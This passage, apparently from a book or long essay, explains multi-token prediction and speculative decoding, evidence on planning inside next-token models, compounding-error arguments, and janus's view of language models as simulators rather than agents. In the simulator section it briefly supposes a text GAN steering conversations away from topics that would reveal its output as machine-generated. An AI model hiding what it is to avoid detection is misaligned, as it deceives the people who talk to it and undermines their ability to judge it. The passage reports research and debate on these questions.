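Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, trained a very small model (16 million parameters) with 16 heads, each predicting a token one step further ahead than the one before. The loss rose with each step, and the more distant heads also improved more slowly.

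DeepSeek's module receives the intervening token during training, but it is at a disadvantage because that token passes through only one layer, compared with 61 in the trunk of DeepSeek-V3.

### Drafting and checking

Developers can throw the extra heads away after training, which leaves an ordinary next-token model. They can also keep them to speed up generation, through a method called speculative decoding:

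1. The next-token head chooses a token, and the extra heads draft the ones after it.
2. The network reads the whole draft in one pass. This works for the same reason that it can compute all the predictions for a training passage at once.
3. The program compares each drafted token with the one the next-token head would have chosen there. It keeps the draft up to the first mismatch, puts in the next-token head's own choice at that point, and starts again.

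As with diffusion, the extra arithmetic in each pass adds little time when a chip serves a single user. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* that exact checking gives the same text the next-token head would produce alone, if that head always picks its most likely token. Accepting any drafted token among the head's top few choices is faster but may change the text.

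When the program draws tokens at random, it needs a different test. In the Walden Pond example, suppose that the next-token head gives "blue", "clear" and "green" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the drafting head gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The program draws a word from the draft probabilities and keeps it with probability min(1, next-token probability / draft probability). So it always keeps "blue", keeps "clear" two-thirds of the time and keeps "green" half the time. The kept words make up 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 of all draws. In the remaining 20% of cases, the program replaces the rejected word with one to which the drafting head gave too low a probability, which here can only be "blue". The final shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same as the next-token head's, so a bad draft slows the program down but doesn't change the output probabilities.

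In DeepSeek-V3, the next-token head accepted 85% to 90% of the drafted tokens, so each pass yielded nearly 1.9 tokens and generation ran 1.8 times as fast. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports 80% to 90% acceptance in practical use, and notes that drafting shortens the wait for each user but slightly reduces total throughput. Gloeckle and colleagues' four-token model ran 3.0 times as fast on code, where an average of 2.5 of its 3 drafted tokens were accepted, and 2.7 times as fast on ordinary text.

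### Early gains on code

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly to write code. Multi-token prediction hurt the smallest models and helped the largest. The 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises, than a comparable model trained on next-token prediction.

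These gains were uneven. In models with 7 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, predicting four tokens raised the share of MBPP problems solved on the first try from 30.0% to 33.8%, but lowered it from 2.8% to 1.6% on a harder set of exercises. After a trillion tokens (four passes over the data), the MBPP gain had shrunk to 2.4 points and the first-try gain on HumanEval had disappeared. For models trained on ordinary text, four-token prediction improved summaries but slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice tests. Two-token prediction improved scores on school mathematics after 200 billion tokens but lowered them after 500 billion.

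Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that predicting several tokens at once helps because it gives more weight in training to choice points, hard-to-predict tokens that determine what comes after. Suppose a model predicts three tokens from every position, and a choice point A determines the next two tokens, B and C. Three loss terms score predictions of A, two score predictions of B made before A was visible, and one scores a prediction of C made before A was visible. The choice therefore affects six terms, compared with three for an ordinary token. For a model that predicts n tokens, the counts are n(n+1)/2 for a choice point and n for an ordinary token. This reasoning doesn't apply to DeepSeek's design, because the module that predicts B already has A as input.

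DeepSeek nevertheless found gains when it compared models with and without the extra module at two sizes. In the larger pair, with 229 billion parameters, HumanEval rose from 44.5% to 53.7% and school mathematics from 72.3% to 74.0%, while MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is about 15 more problems solved. The loss on a general text collection was nearly the same with and without the module. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) points out that this comparison also leaves out the extra training time.

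### Small models and general benchmarks

*KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean-English model, describes a trial using 1.3-billion-parameter models and 60 billion training tokens. Next-token prediction averaged 43.38 over nine scores, while DeepSeek-style multi-token prediction averaged 41.35, so the developers chose next-token prediction for their 10.8-billion-parameter model. Multi-token prediction did better on TruthfulQA and two other question sets, which they think suggests that it helps with factual recall or multi-step reasoning. That seems doubtful, because it scored only 49.12 on easy science questions, compared with 65.24 for next-token prediction. TruthfulQA tests for popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned less from its training text may have picked up fewer of them.

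Zuhri and colleagues found that the problem persisted in larger models on general benchmarks. They trained models on up to 104 billion tokens, and at 7 billion parameters the version with parallel heads did worse than plain next-token prediction on seven of nine tests. They suspected that predicting exact tokens far ahead is too hard to help the model learn. Their alternative, token-order prediction, trains the model to rank tokens by how soon they will next appear. It adds one output layer and no transformer layers. Token-order prediction beat next-token prediction on seven of the nine tests at 7 billion parameters, though after further training on code it did slightly worse on HumanEval.

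Part of the deficit in such comparisons may come from how researchers match model sizes. Both Gloeckle and colleagues and Zuhri and colleagues removed a layer from the trunk for every head they added, and a small network has few layers to spare. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters, and used 12% to 21% more text for those that predicted extra tokens, to make up for their added parameters. Those models still did worse on a suite of 22 general tests, scoring 39.31 with Gloeckle-style heads and 35.81 with DeepSeek-style modules, compared with 40.43 for next-token prediction.

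The paper's own method, LightMTP, has the model predict its future internal representations instead of its future tokens. A small added network, at most 1% of the parameters, takes the representation at one position and predicts the one the model will form several tokens later. This interferes less with next-token prediction because it doesn't require predicting exact words, and the average score on the 22 tests was 40.30, almost the same as the plain model's.

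Predicting extra tokens did help when the task required looking ahead. Czinczoll and colleagues also trained models on Countdown, a puzzle where players combine four numbers to reach a target. The plain next-token model solved 46.4% of puzzles with new targets, LightMTP up to 56.7%, and a version of Gloeckle's heads up to 58.9%. The first equation these models wrote more often left the target reachable, so their gains didn't come only from better arithmetic.

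The DeepSeek-style results vary so much between teams that they are weak evidence about DeepSeek's design. After training on mathematics, Zuhri and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter version solved 7.5% of school problems, against 53.5% for next-token prediction. Czinczoll and colleagues' version almost entirely failed at code. Neither DeepSeek nor Teoh, who used the same design in much smaller models, saw failures like these. Czinczoll and colleagues say that their versions differ from the published ones, and differences like these seem more likely to have caused the failures than the basic idea.

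### Removing the noise

In October 2026, Teoh proposed a reason for the interference and a way to remove it. An extra head predicts a token some steps early, and the next-token head predicts the same token later, once all the text before it is visible. Call their probabilities p and q, and let x be 1 for the token that actually came and 0 for every other. Ordinary training pushes the extra head's scores by x − p, which splits into two parts:

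x − p = (q − p) + (x − q)

The first part pulls the extra head toward the model's own next-token prediction. The second, the residual, is the next-token head's error on that token. With the Walden Pond probabilities from the drafting example, the pushes on "blue", "clear" and "green" are:

| Word that came | Total push | Pull toward next-token head | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | +0.3, −0.2, −0.1 |
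| clear | −0.5, +0.7, −0.2 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.7, +0.8, −0.1 |
| green | −0.5, −0.3, +0.8 | +0.2, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.7, −0.2, +0.9 |

The pull is the same whichever word appears, while the residual varies widely. As the next-token head improves, the useful correction in the residual shrinks, but the sampling noise remains.

Teoh measured the pull and the residual in models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, each with three extra heads and a λ of 1. The residual made up about 80% of the extra heads' gradient in the trunk. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 4.1 times lower than the pull's in the smallest model and 4.6 times lower in the largest. Moving the trunk's output slightly in the pull's direction reduced the next-token loss, while moving it slightly in the residual's direction increased the loss.

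The next-token head has already computed the residual for its own training. Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, sends a copy with the sign reversed into the extra head, where the copy cancels the residual and leaves only the pull. This requires changing one line of code and adds almost no computation. The next-token head and the output layer that all the heads share still learn from the real text.

| Parameters | Perplexity: next-token only | Perplexity: standard multi-token | Perplexity: Soft-MTP | Accuracy: next-token only | Accuracy: standard multi-token | Accuracy: Soft-MTP |
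|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 | 47.42 | 46.84 | 46.91 |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 | 50.79 | 50.38 | 50.46 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 | 54.79 | 54.47 | 55.01 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 | 56.75 | 56.80 | 57.31 |

Perplexity is measured on held-out educational web text, and accuracy is averaged over eight benchmarks. Removing the residual helped at every size. It also made the drafts slightly better, which sped up generation by a further 1.4% to 1.5%. When Teoh fine-tuned the largest models on mathematics and code with the next-token loss alone, Soft-MTP did better than standard multi-token prediction on seven of eight measures. On school mathematics, for example, next-token prediction scored 47.7%, the standard method 48.6% and Soft-MTP 49.7%.

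The case against plain next-token prediction is weaker. The plain model still had the lowest perplexity on this kind of text at every size, and Soft-MTP's lead in accuracy at 1.2 billion parameters is about half a point. That lead could be due to chance, since five next-token models that Czinczoll and colleagues trained from different random starts had a standard deviation of 0.68 points on their own test suite. The comparison also gave every model the same amount of text, although by Teoh's figures the three extra heads raised the arithmetic per token by 26% at 1.2 billion parameters. A developer could have used that extra computation to train the plain model on more text. The overhead should matter less for a very large model with a single extra module.

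### Which models use it

Teoh lists DeepSeek-V3 and V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models that use multi-token prediction. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) adds MiMo, LongCat and Qwen3-Next. The developers of all these models publish their training methods, so the lists are weak evidence of how common the technique is elsewhere. Faster drafting has become more valuable because reinforcement learning requires models to generate huge numbers of rollouts, and generating them is often the slowest part of the process.

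According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek has since moved drafting out of pretraining in one of its models. It trained a separate drafting network, DSpark, after pretraining, with the main model frozen. DSpark drafts five tokens at a time, accounts for how they depend on one another, and estimates how many are worth checking. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), multi-token heads made generation 1.80 to 1.93 times as fast on a 285-billion-parameter model, and DSpark made it 2.67 to 3.77 times as fast. Developers who only want speed may not need multi-token prediction in pretraining, though Teoh considers it an open question how well such add-ons work with a model that never learned to look ahead.

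### Why the next-token loss stays

None of these methods replaces the next-token loss. A program that generates text needs the probability of each token given all the tokens before it, and only the next-token head is trained to supply this using the full depth of the network. Parallel heads can't safely generate several tokens without a check. Token-order prediction gives a ranking, which is enough to pick the most likely token but not to sample tokens according to their probabilities. *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss on the model's internal representation of the next token and reports better scores for models of up to 9 billion parameters, but it also keeps the next-token loss.

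The extra losses don't change the ideal prediction either. A perfect next-token predictor already determines the probability of every later token:

p(second token | text) = Σ p(first token | text) · p(second token | text, first token)

The sum runs over every possible first token. In the city example, the probability of "York" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The extra loss can only change how close a finite network comes to the ideal and which features it learns during training.

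Multi-token prediction doesn't produce a different kind of system. Its targets still come from documents that someone has already written or, in Soft-MTP, from the model's own predictions about those documents, and as in ordinary pretraining, there are no rollouts. But it does seem to improve foresight. When Czinczoll and colleagues tried to read later tokens from their models' internal representations, they generally had more success with models trained to look ahead, and the Countdown results suggest that those models use the information.

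## Does training on one token at a time stop a model from planning ahead?

Critics often call next-token prediction myopic, but they use the word for three different claims:

- While predicting the next token, the model computes nothing about the tokens after it.
- When the model reads its own output, errors pile up until a long answer is almost sure to be wrong.
- The model does not choose a token for its effect on what it will later have to predict.

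Only the last of these follows from the loss, and even that holds only as long as people write the training text.

### Why a next-token model looks ahead at all

Sometimes the next token depends on a later one. When a user asks Claude what to call someone who studies the stars, it answers "An astronomer". Choosing "An" over "A" requires predicting that the following word will start with a vowel. An Anthropic researcher gives this example in the discussion under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* and calls it planning on a very small scale.

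Attention provides another reason. At each position, a transformer computes internal vectors called hidden states, and later positions draw on them. The loss at a later position therefore depends on work done earlier, and gradient descent adjusts that earlier work too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient of the total loss as a double sum:

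gradient = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

Here ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, and θᵢ is the weights as used at position i. The weights are the same at every position, but the formula counts each use separately. The terms with j = i improve the model's prediction at position i. The terms with j > i train the model to compute things at position i that will be useful later, even if this makes the current prediction somewhat worse.

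janus (2023), in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, gives the example of "The Eiffel Tower". Models start retrieving facts such as the tower's location as soon as they read the name, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

Wu and colleagues wanted to know how much of this is real preparation. A model might compute something now only because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or the features that help with the current token might happen to help with later ones too, which they call breadcrumbs. To separate the two, they trained some models with all the j > i terms deleted. Later positions in these models could still read earlier hidden states, but those states weren't trained to help later positions.

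Pre-caching was essential in an artificial task. The network read a stream of random numbers and usually had to repeat the current one, but occasionally had to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and add up the results. A two-layer network can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each one when the number arrives. With ordinary training, the network learned to do this even when it had to give the sum only 1% of the time. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 when it was trained with the terms deleted and 1.26 for always answering zero.

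Predicting ordinary language required much less preparation for later tokens. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design, the loss was 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 when the terms that train the model to prepare for later tokens were deleted. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so about 94% of the benefit of context remained without those terms. In another set of models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between the two training methods grew with model size. janus describes the same trend in informal experiments, without giving figures. Wu and colleagues used sequences of only 64 tokens, which leaves little room for long-range preparation, so the small gap they found probably understates how much large models prepare.

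### A graph on which training misses the plan

A model can have a reason to look ahead and still not learn how. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed this with a puzzle they call the path-star task, in which several separate paths lead out from one central point. Suppose there are two:

4 → 17 → 62 → 8

4 → 35 → 51 → 90

The prompt lists the six links in random order and then gives the start, 4, and the goal, 90. The answer is 4, 35, 51, 90, which is easy to find by working backwards because only one link leads into each of 90, 51 and 35.

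Teacher forcing lets the model avoid working backwards. When it predicts 51, the correct 35 is already in its input, so it only has to look up the link that starts at 35. It gets 90 from 51 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. The model soon masters the lookup, and after that it learns nothing about planning from these later steps.

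That leaves the choice between 17 and 35, which a single lookup can't settle. The model has to chain several backward lookups, and one wrong lookup makes the final answer no better than a guess. If each of l lookups has C possible operations, there are Cˡ combinations to search, with only one token of feedback as a guide.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2, and a recurrent network called Mamba on 200,000 of these graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did about as well as picking a path at random, getting roughly half right with two paths and a fifth with five.

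Two further tests support the explanation. When the researchers inserted the first step of a random path into the answer, nearly all the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the training answers listed the path from the goal back to the start, even models trained from scratch could learn the task. The researchers then tried "teacherless" training, which hides the earlier steps of the answer so that the model must predict the whole path from the prompt. This was too hard in most cases, but it worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the last steps first.

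The loss favours planning here, since on a new graph with two paths, a model that plans avoids the one bit of loss that a model that guesses incurs at the first step. Gradient descent didn't find a solution that plans, and the models must have memorised the first steps of their training graphs instead. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the Clever Hans account as a hypothesis, and notes that teacherless training did not work consistently.

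The problem may be easy to fix. Zuhri and colleagues found that plain next-token training and both kinds of multi-token prediction failed on a star graph, while their token-order loss succeeded, even though the model still learned under teacher forcing. A model that writes out its reasoning could presumably also list the path backwards before answering, which would make the hard first step another lookup.

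Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that something similar happens with stories. A novelist may need to know the backstory before inventing the conflict, but a model that always sees the conflict and backstory can learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to set up those resolutions.

### Tasks with many right answers

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a milder form of the same problem in open-ended tasks. One of their examples is the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." Whoever made it up had to think of sneakers before writing the question.

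In their version, a model sees examples that list two siblings and then their parent, drawn from a hidden family tree, and it has to produce new valid triples. The natural method is to pick a parent and then two of its children. But under teacher forcing, the model predicts the parent with both children in view, which is another easy lookup. It then has to learn which second child can follow each first child. If every parent has 100 children, the model has to learn roughly 10,000 pairs per parent instead of 100 parent-child links.

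The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and not duplicates of one another. When they fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on four tasks, adding a teacherless loss to the next-token loss raised the score on all four. The score rose nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved finding connections in a hidden graph. The next-token models scored lower mainly because they repeated training examples. In models of under 100 million parameters, teacherless training gave little or no benefit, while text diffusion scored up to five times as high as next-token training.

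Unlike in the path-star result, the next-token models did learn the task. They only needed more data, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as the data grows. The gap was also much smaller on real text. When they fine-tuned models to summarise news articles, the larger teacherless models gave slightly more varied summaries on one dataset, and the effect was not always noticeable on the other. They didn't test reinforcement learning or written reasoning.

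They also got more variety without changing the loss. They put a meaningless random string in front of each training example, then gave the trained model new random strings. The model produced varied, valid answers even when it always chose its most likely token. They suggest that the string lets the model select one idea before it starts writing, though they admit they don't really understand why it works.

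### Looking for plans inside the network

Experiments with small models on artificial puzzles are weak evidence about what large models have learned from ordinary text, so other researchers have looked for plans in the hidden states of larger models. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a later word from a hidden state. But successful prediction doesn't prove the model has a plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the future output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the answer.

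Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of the planned word that causes it to write that word later, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to the planned one, which they call backward planning.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example of planning. It studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets, using auxiliary networks to break the model's activity into features, each of which ideally responds to a single concept. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a "rabbit" feature was already active before it began the second line. When the researchers altered features like this one, both the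 rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. This is strong evidence of planning in that model, but Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been through post-training, which may have contributed to the planning.

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in five open Qwen-3 models, also post-trained, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first gave the models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer, "accountant", needs "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Making those features five times as strong often corrected a model's wrong choice.

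The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed couplets about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning ahead. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the words before it led into the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models therefore showed little sign of backward planning, even though they could plan forward.

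Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the hidden state at a couplet's line break could detect the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced this state with one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched up to 63% of completions to the other rhyme, and they traced most of the effect to five attention heads. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

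The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The experiment is evidence of forward planning only, because it didn't test whether Gemma's second line leads up to its rhyme. But it shows how misleading probes can be, since all three models had the information at the line break and only one used it. On ordinary text, even the probes found little, and for a token eight places ahead they did about as well as guessing from word frequencies.

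Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" as input at the next step. Reinforcement learning may encourage more planning, because the model learns from its own rollouts, where its mistakes stay in the input.

Next-token models can therefore compute information about later tokens. In the open models researchers have examined, though, this planning is mostly short-range, differs between models of similar size, and tends to increase with scale.

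### Do errors have to pile up?

The case for compounding errors is usually associated with Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, lets e be the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

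If e is 1%, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that fixing the problem requires a major redesign. He was still saying so in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

Unlike the 200-token calculation given earlier, LeCun's allows for many acceptable answers. But it assumes that every token has the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

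The risk is certainly not the same for every token. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. They propose separate error rates for k "key" tokens and for all the others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If each of 1,000 tokens carries a 1% risk of error, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.004%, but it rises to 40% if only 90 key tokens carry that risk. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text as it gets longer, though, the chance still falls exponentially, to about 0.01% at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or stops growing. That is plausible for an essay with a few central decisions but less so for a long calculation. They haven't fitted their model to data.

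Dropping independence doesn't necessarily help, because one error can make the next more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when the digits before it were correct. One suggested explanation is that a model can detect that its text has gone wrong and then continues it as wrong text. This would make sense for a predictor, since documents that contain some mistakes tend to contain more. In a simple model from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), each earlier error adds a little to the risk, which then grows as

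q_t ≈ q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

where q is the risk at the first step and c is the strength of the effect. If both are 1%, the risk at step 100 is about 2.7%. (These are invented numbers, and the paper doesn't estimate real ones.)

The most important assumption is that the model can't recover from an error. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which LeCun cites in support, includes a calculation that allows for recovery. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability at most c. In the long run, the chance of being wrong is then at least 1 − c/(c + ε). With no recovery, this minimum is 100%. With ε at 1% and c at 10%, it is only about 9%, however long the chain gets. In the paper, recovery happens by luck, when a wrong input happens to give the right output. A model that checks its work could recover much more often.

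Models correct themselves in the middle of an answer, and Arbuzov and colleagues say this is routine. They also cite an experiment in which taking a majority vote over several attempts raised scores on school mathematics by 17.9 points. Voting could not help that much if every attempt failed in the same way.

Compounding errors are a danger when every step has to be right and nothing checks the result. But (1 − e)ⁿ doesn't set a general limit on next-token models, because it ignores their ability to recover from mistakes. On the path-star task, the model fails before errors can compound, because it never learned the first step. Checking the result would still reveal the mistake, but the model could only try the other paths at random.

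### Choosing words for their effects

janus uses the term "consequence-blind" for a system whose choices don't depend on their effects. Teacher forcing makes pretraining consequence-blind: a model's hidden states affect its later predictions, but its output probabilities do not.

Suppose passages about Walden Pond become very easy to predict after the word "clear" and stay hard to predict after "blue". A writer could make the rest of the passage easier to predict by choosing "clear", but a model in training gains nothing by favouring it, because giving "clear" more than its true probability raises the expected loss on that word and doesn't change the rest of the document.

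In a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, Caspar Oesterheld separates the two effects with a three-part toy model. The first part summarizes a text, the second uses the summary to predict the next item, and the third uses the summary and the real next item to predict the one after that. Training may well make the summary worse for the first prediction to improve the second. But it never shapes the first prediction to influence the second, because no other part takes that prediction as input.

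So ordinary pretraining does not reward a model for choosing tokens based on their later effects. But janus warns that a model could still acquire habits that the training signal never rewarded. The argument also assumes that the training text does not depend on the model's own predictions, which may no longer be true once developers train on text that models have written.

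## Is a next-token predictor a simulator rather than an agent?

Writers on AI safety used to assume that a powerful AI would be an agent, a system that chooses its actions to bring about some goal. In September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, janus argued in *Simulators* that next-token prediction leads to something different. The argument builds on the consequence-blindness of pretraining and runs roughly as follows:

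1. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the training text.
2. That text records people with incompatible aims, and much of it doesn't record anyone pursuing an aim.
3. Pretraining never samples the model's outputs and scores what they lead to.
4. Pretraining therefore gives a model no reason to prefer one outcome to another, although it does teach the model to write like people who have such preferences.

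janus calls such a model a simulator when a program samples from it in a loop, and calls the characters it generates simulacra.

The training text is a poor record of any single goal. One web page argues for a tax and another argues against it. People act from habit or by mistake, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, report a fact. Log loss also requires a predictor to spread its probability more widely when it knows less, whereas an agent has no general reason to act more randomly when it knows less. janus concludes that the ideal predictor of such data wouldn't look like a system that maximises something.

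janus uses a type of image generator called a GAN to show what changes when training does score samples. One network makes images and is scored on how well they fool a second network, which is trained to tell them from real ones. One GAN for anime portraits always drew characters with their hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw convincingly. It could avoid the hard cases because it controlled which images the second network judged. A language model in pretraining can't avoid hard passages this way. A text GAN might steer conversations away from topics that would reveal its text as generated, and janus would be willing to call that an agent that wants to role-play accurately.

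### The rule and the characters

*Simulators* compares a language model to the laws of physics and the text so far to the state of the world. Each application of the law adds a token. Characters develop under the law and can have goals that the law doesn't have, just as students have goals that the laws of physics don't. One student can fail an exam and another can pass it under the same physical laws, and nobody concludes from the failure that the laws haven't mastered the course.

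This helps explain why a model can fail a test with one prompt and pass it with another. janus quotes a GPT-3 user who got the right answer only after telling the model to simulate a very smart version of itself. But janus acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. A student's knowledge is in the arrangement of the student's brain, while much of what a language model's characters know is in the model's weights, which correspond to the law in the analogy.

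The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested something similar in 2020, in his contribution to *Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. He wrote that GPT-3 did not look much like an agent and was more like a chameleon that could take the shape of many agents, or an engine that could drive them. If so, he thought, we should perhaps look for agency in the systems it drives.

janus turns the distinction into what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis: a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. This follows from an older claim in AI safety, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, if we also assume that agents can be predicted. A better predictor of chess games, for example, will also be better at predicting a beginner's blunders. So a falling loss doesn't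 have to make the characters more capable or more single-minded. The model may also write a villain's downfall as readily as the villain's plan, because stories often go that way.

The thesis is about what a predictor can generate, not which characters a particular prompt will produce. janus states it only for a model that has actually acquired the prediction objective.

### One prompt, five kinds of system

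Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave an example in the same collection as Chalmers. If a prompt introduced the writer as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 wrote as Sarah and praised science. If the prompt was "Hi I'm Bob and I think science is all nonsense", it wrote as Bob and disparaged science.

Suppose Bob's prompt continues: "My nephew asked me how old the Earth is, so I told him". Different kinds of AI would treat this text differently (the responses are invented):

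| Kind of system | What its makers optimise it for | What it does with Bob's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A goal, such as raising trust in science | Writes whatever serves the goal, perhaps a Bob who changes his mind |
| Oracle | True answers | Gives the age as about 4.5 billion years |
| Tool | One task, such as correcting spelling | Finds no errors and returns the text |
| Imitator | Doing what people in its data would do in the same situation | Answers as people like Bob do |
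| Simulator | Matching the probabilities of text | Gives most of its probability to dismissive answers, and some to a joke or the right figure |

The imitator and the simulator would be hard to tell apart here. The difference shows when the prompt describes a situation that nobody in the data has been in, such as Bob writing home from a colony on Mars. *Simulators* points out that most prompts that lead to coherent text never occurred in training. Words combine into new situations, and a model that has learned how they combine can continue those too. This is why janus finds "behaviour cloning", the usual term for training an imitator, too narrow. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's slogan that GPTs are "predictors, not imitators" makes a different point, about how hard the prediction task is.)

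A user can also get a simulator to behave like the other systems in the table. To make it act as an oracle, the user writes a prompt that an accurate answer would naturally follow. This works only partly, as an experiment with TruthfulQA showed. With a standard prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. It answered 58% truthfully when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions.

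### Working out who is writing

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) cites that experiment as evidence for a more specific claim than janus's. Andreas argues that language models sometimes infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author, and that these inferences then shape what the models write, much as a person's intentions shape their speech.

The paper's own experiment uses an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of statements A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten statements by one author, with no byline. It's easy to see why predicting such articles requires inferring the author. Suppose A and B are equally large and don't overlap. Before the article starts, the chance that the next statement comes from A is 1/2. If the first k statements all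 come from A, then

P(author believes only A) = 1 / (1 + 2⁻ᵏ)

because an author who believes everything would produce such a run with probability 2⁻ᵏ. After one statement this is 67%, and after five it is 97%. The chance that the next statement also comes from A rises to 83% and then to about 98%. A model that didn't keep track of the author would stay at 50% and have a higher loss.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles. Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. A simple probe on the network's state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98% accuracy. That's about the best possible if each statement is one token, since one in 16 authors who believe everything would have stuck to one set by chance by then. When Andreas started the network in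 the average state for A articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

The network as a whole had no consistent view of this little world, so Andreas concludes that it was clearly not an agent with something to communicate. But it could act like one when put in the right state. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews behaved similarly. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Andreas stresses that such results cover only a small part of what an author believes or wants.

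However, inconsistency is a weak reason to deny that a model is an agent, because an agent can tell different people different things for a purpose, as a con artist does.

### Role play without a player

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) say that chatbots built on base models role-play characters with beliefs and goals. The underlying simulator, in their view, has no beliefs or goals of its own, so they reject the comparison to a con artist. The closest human comparison is an improviser, since a scripted actor's character is settled in advance.

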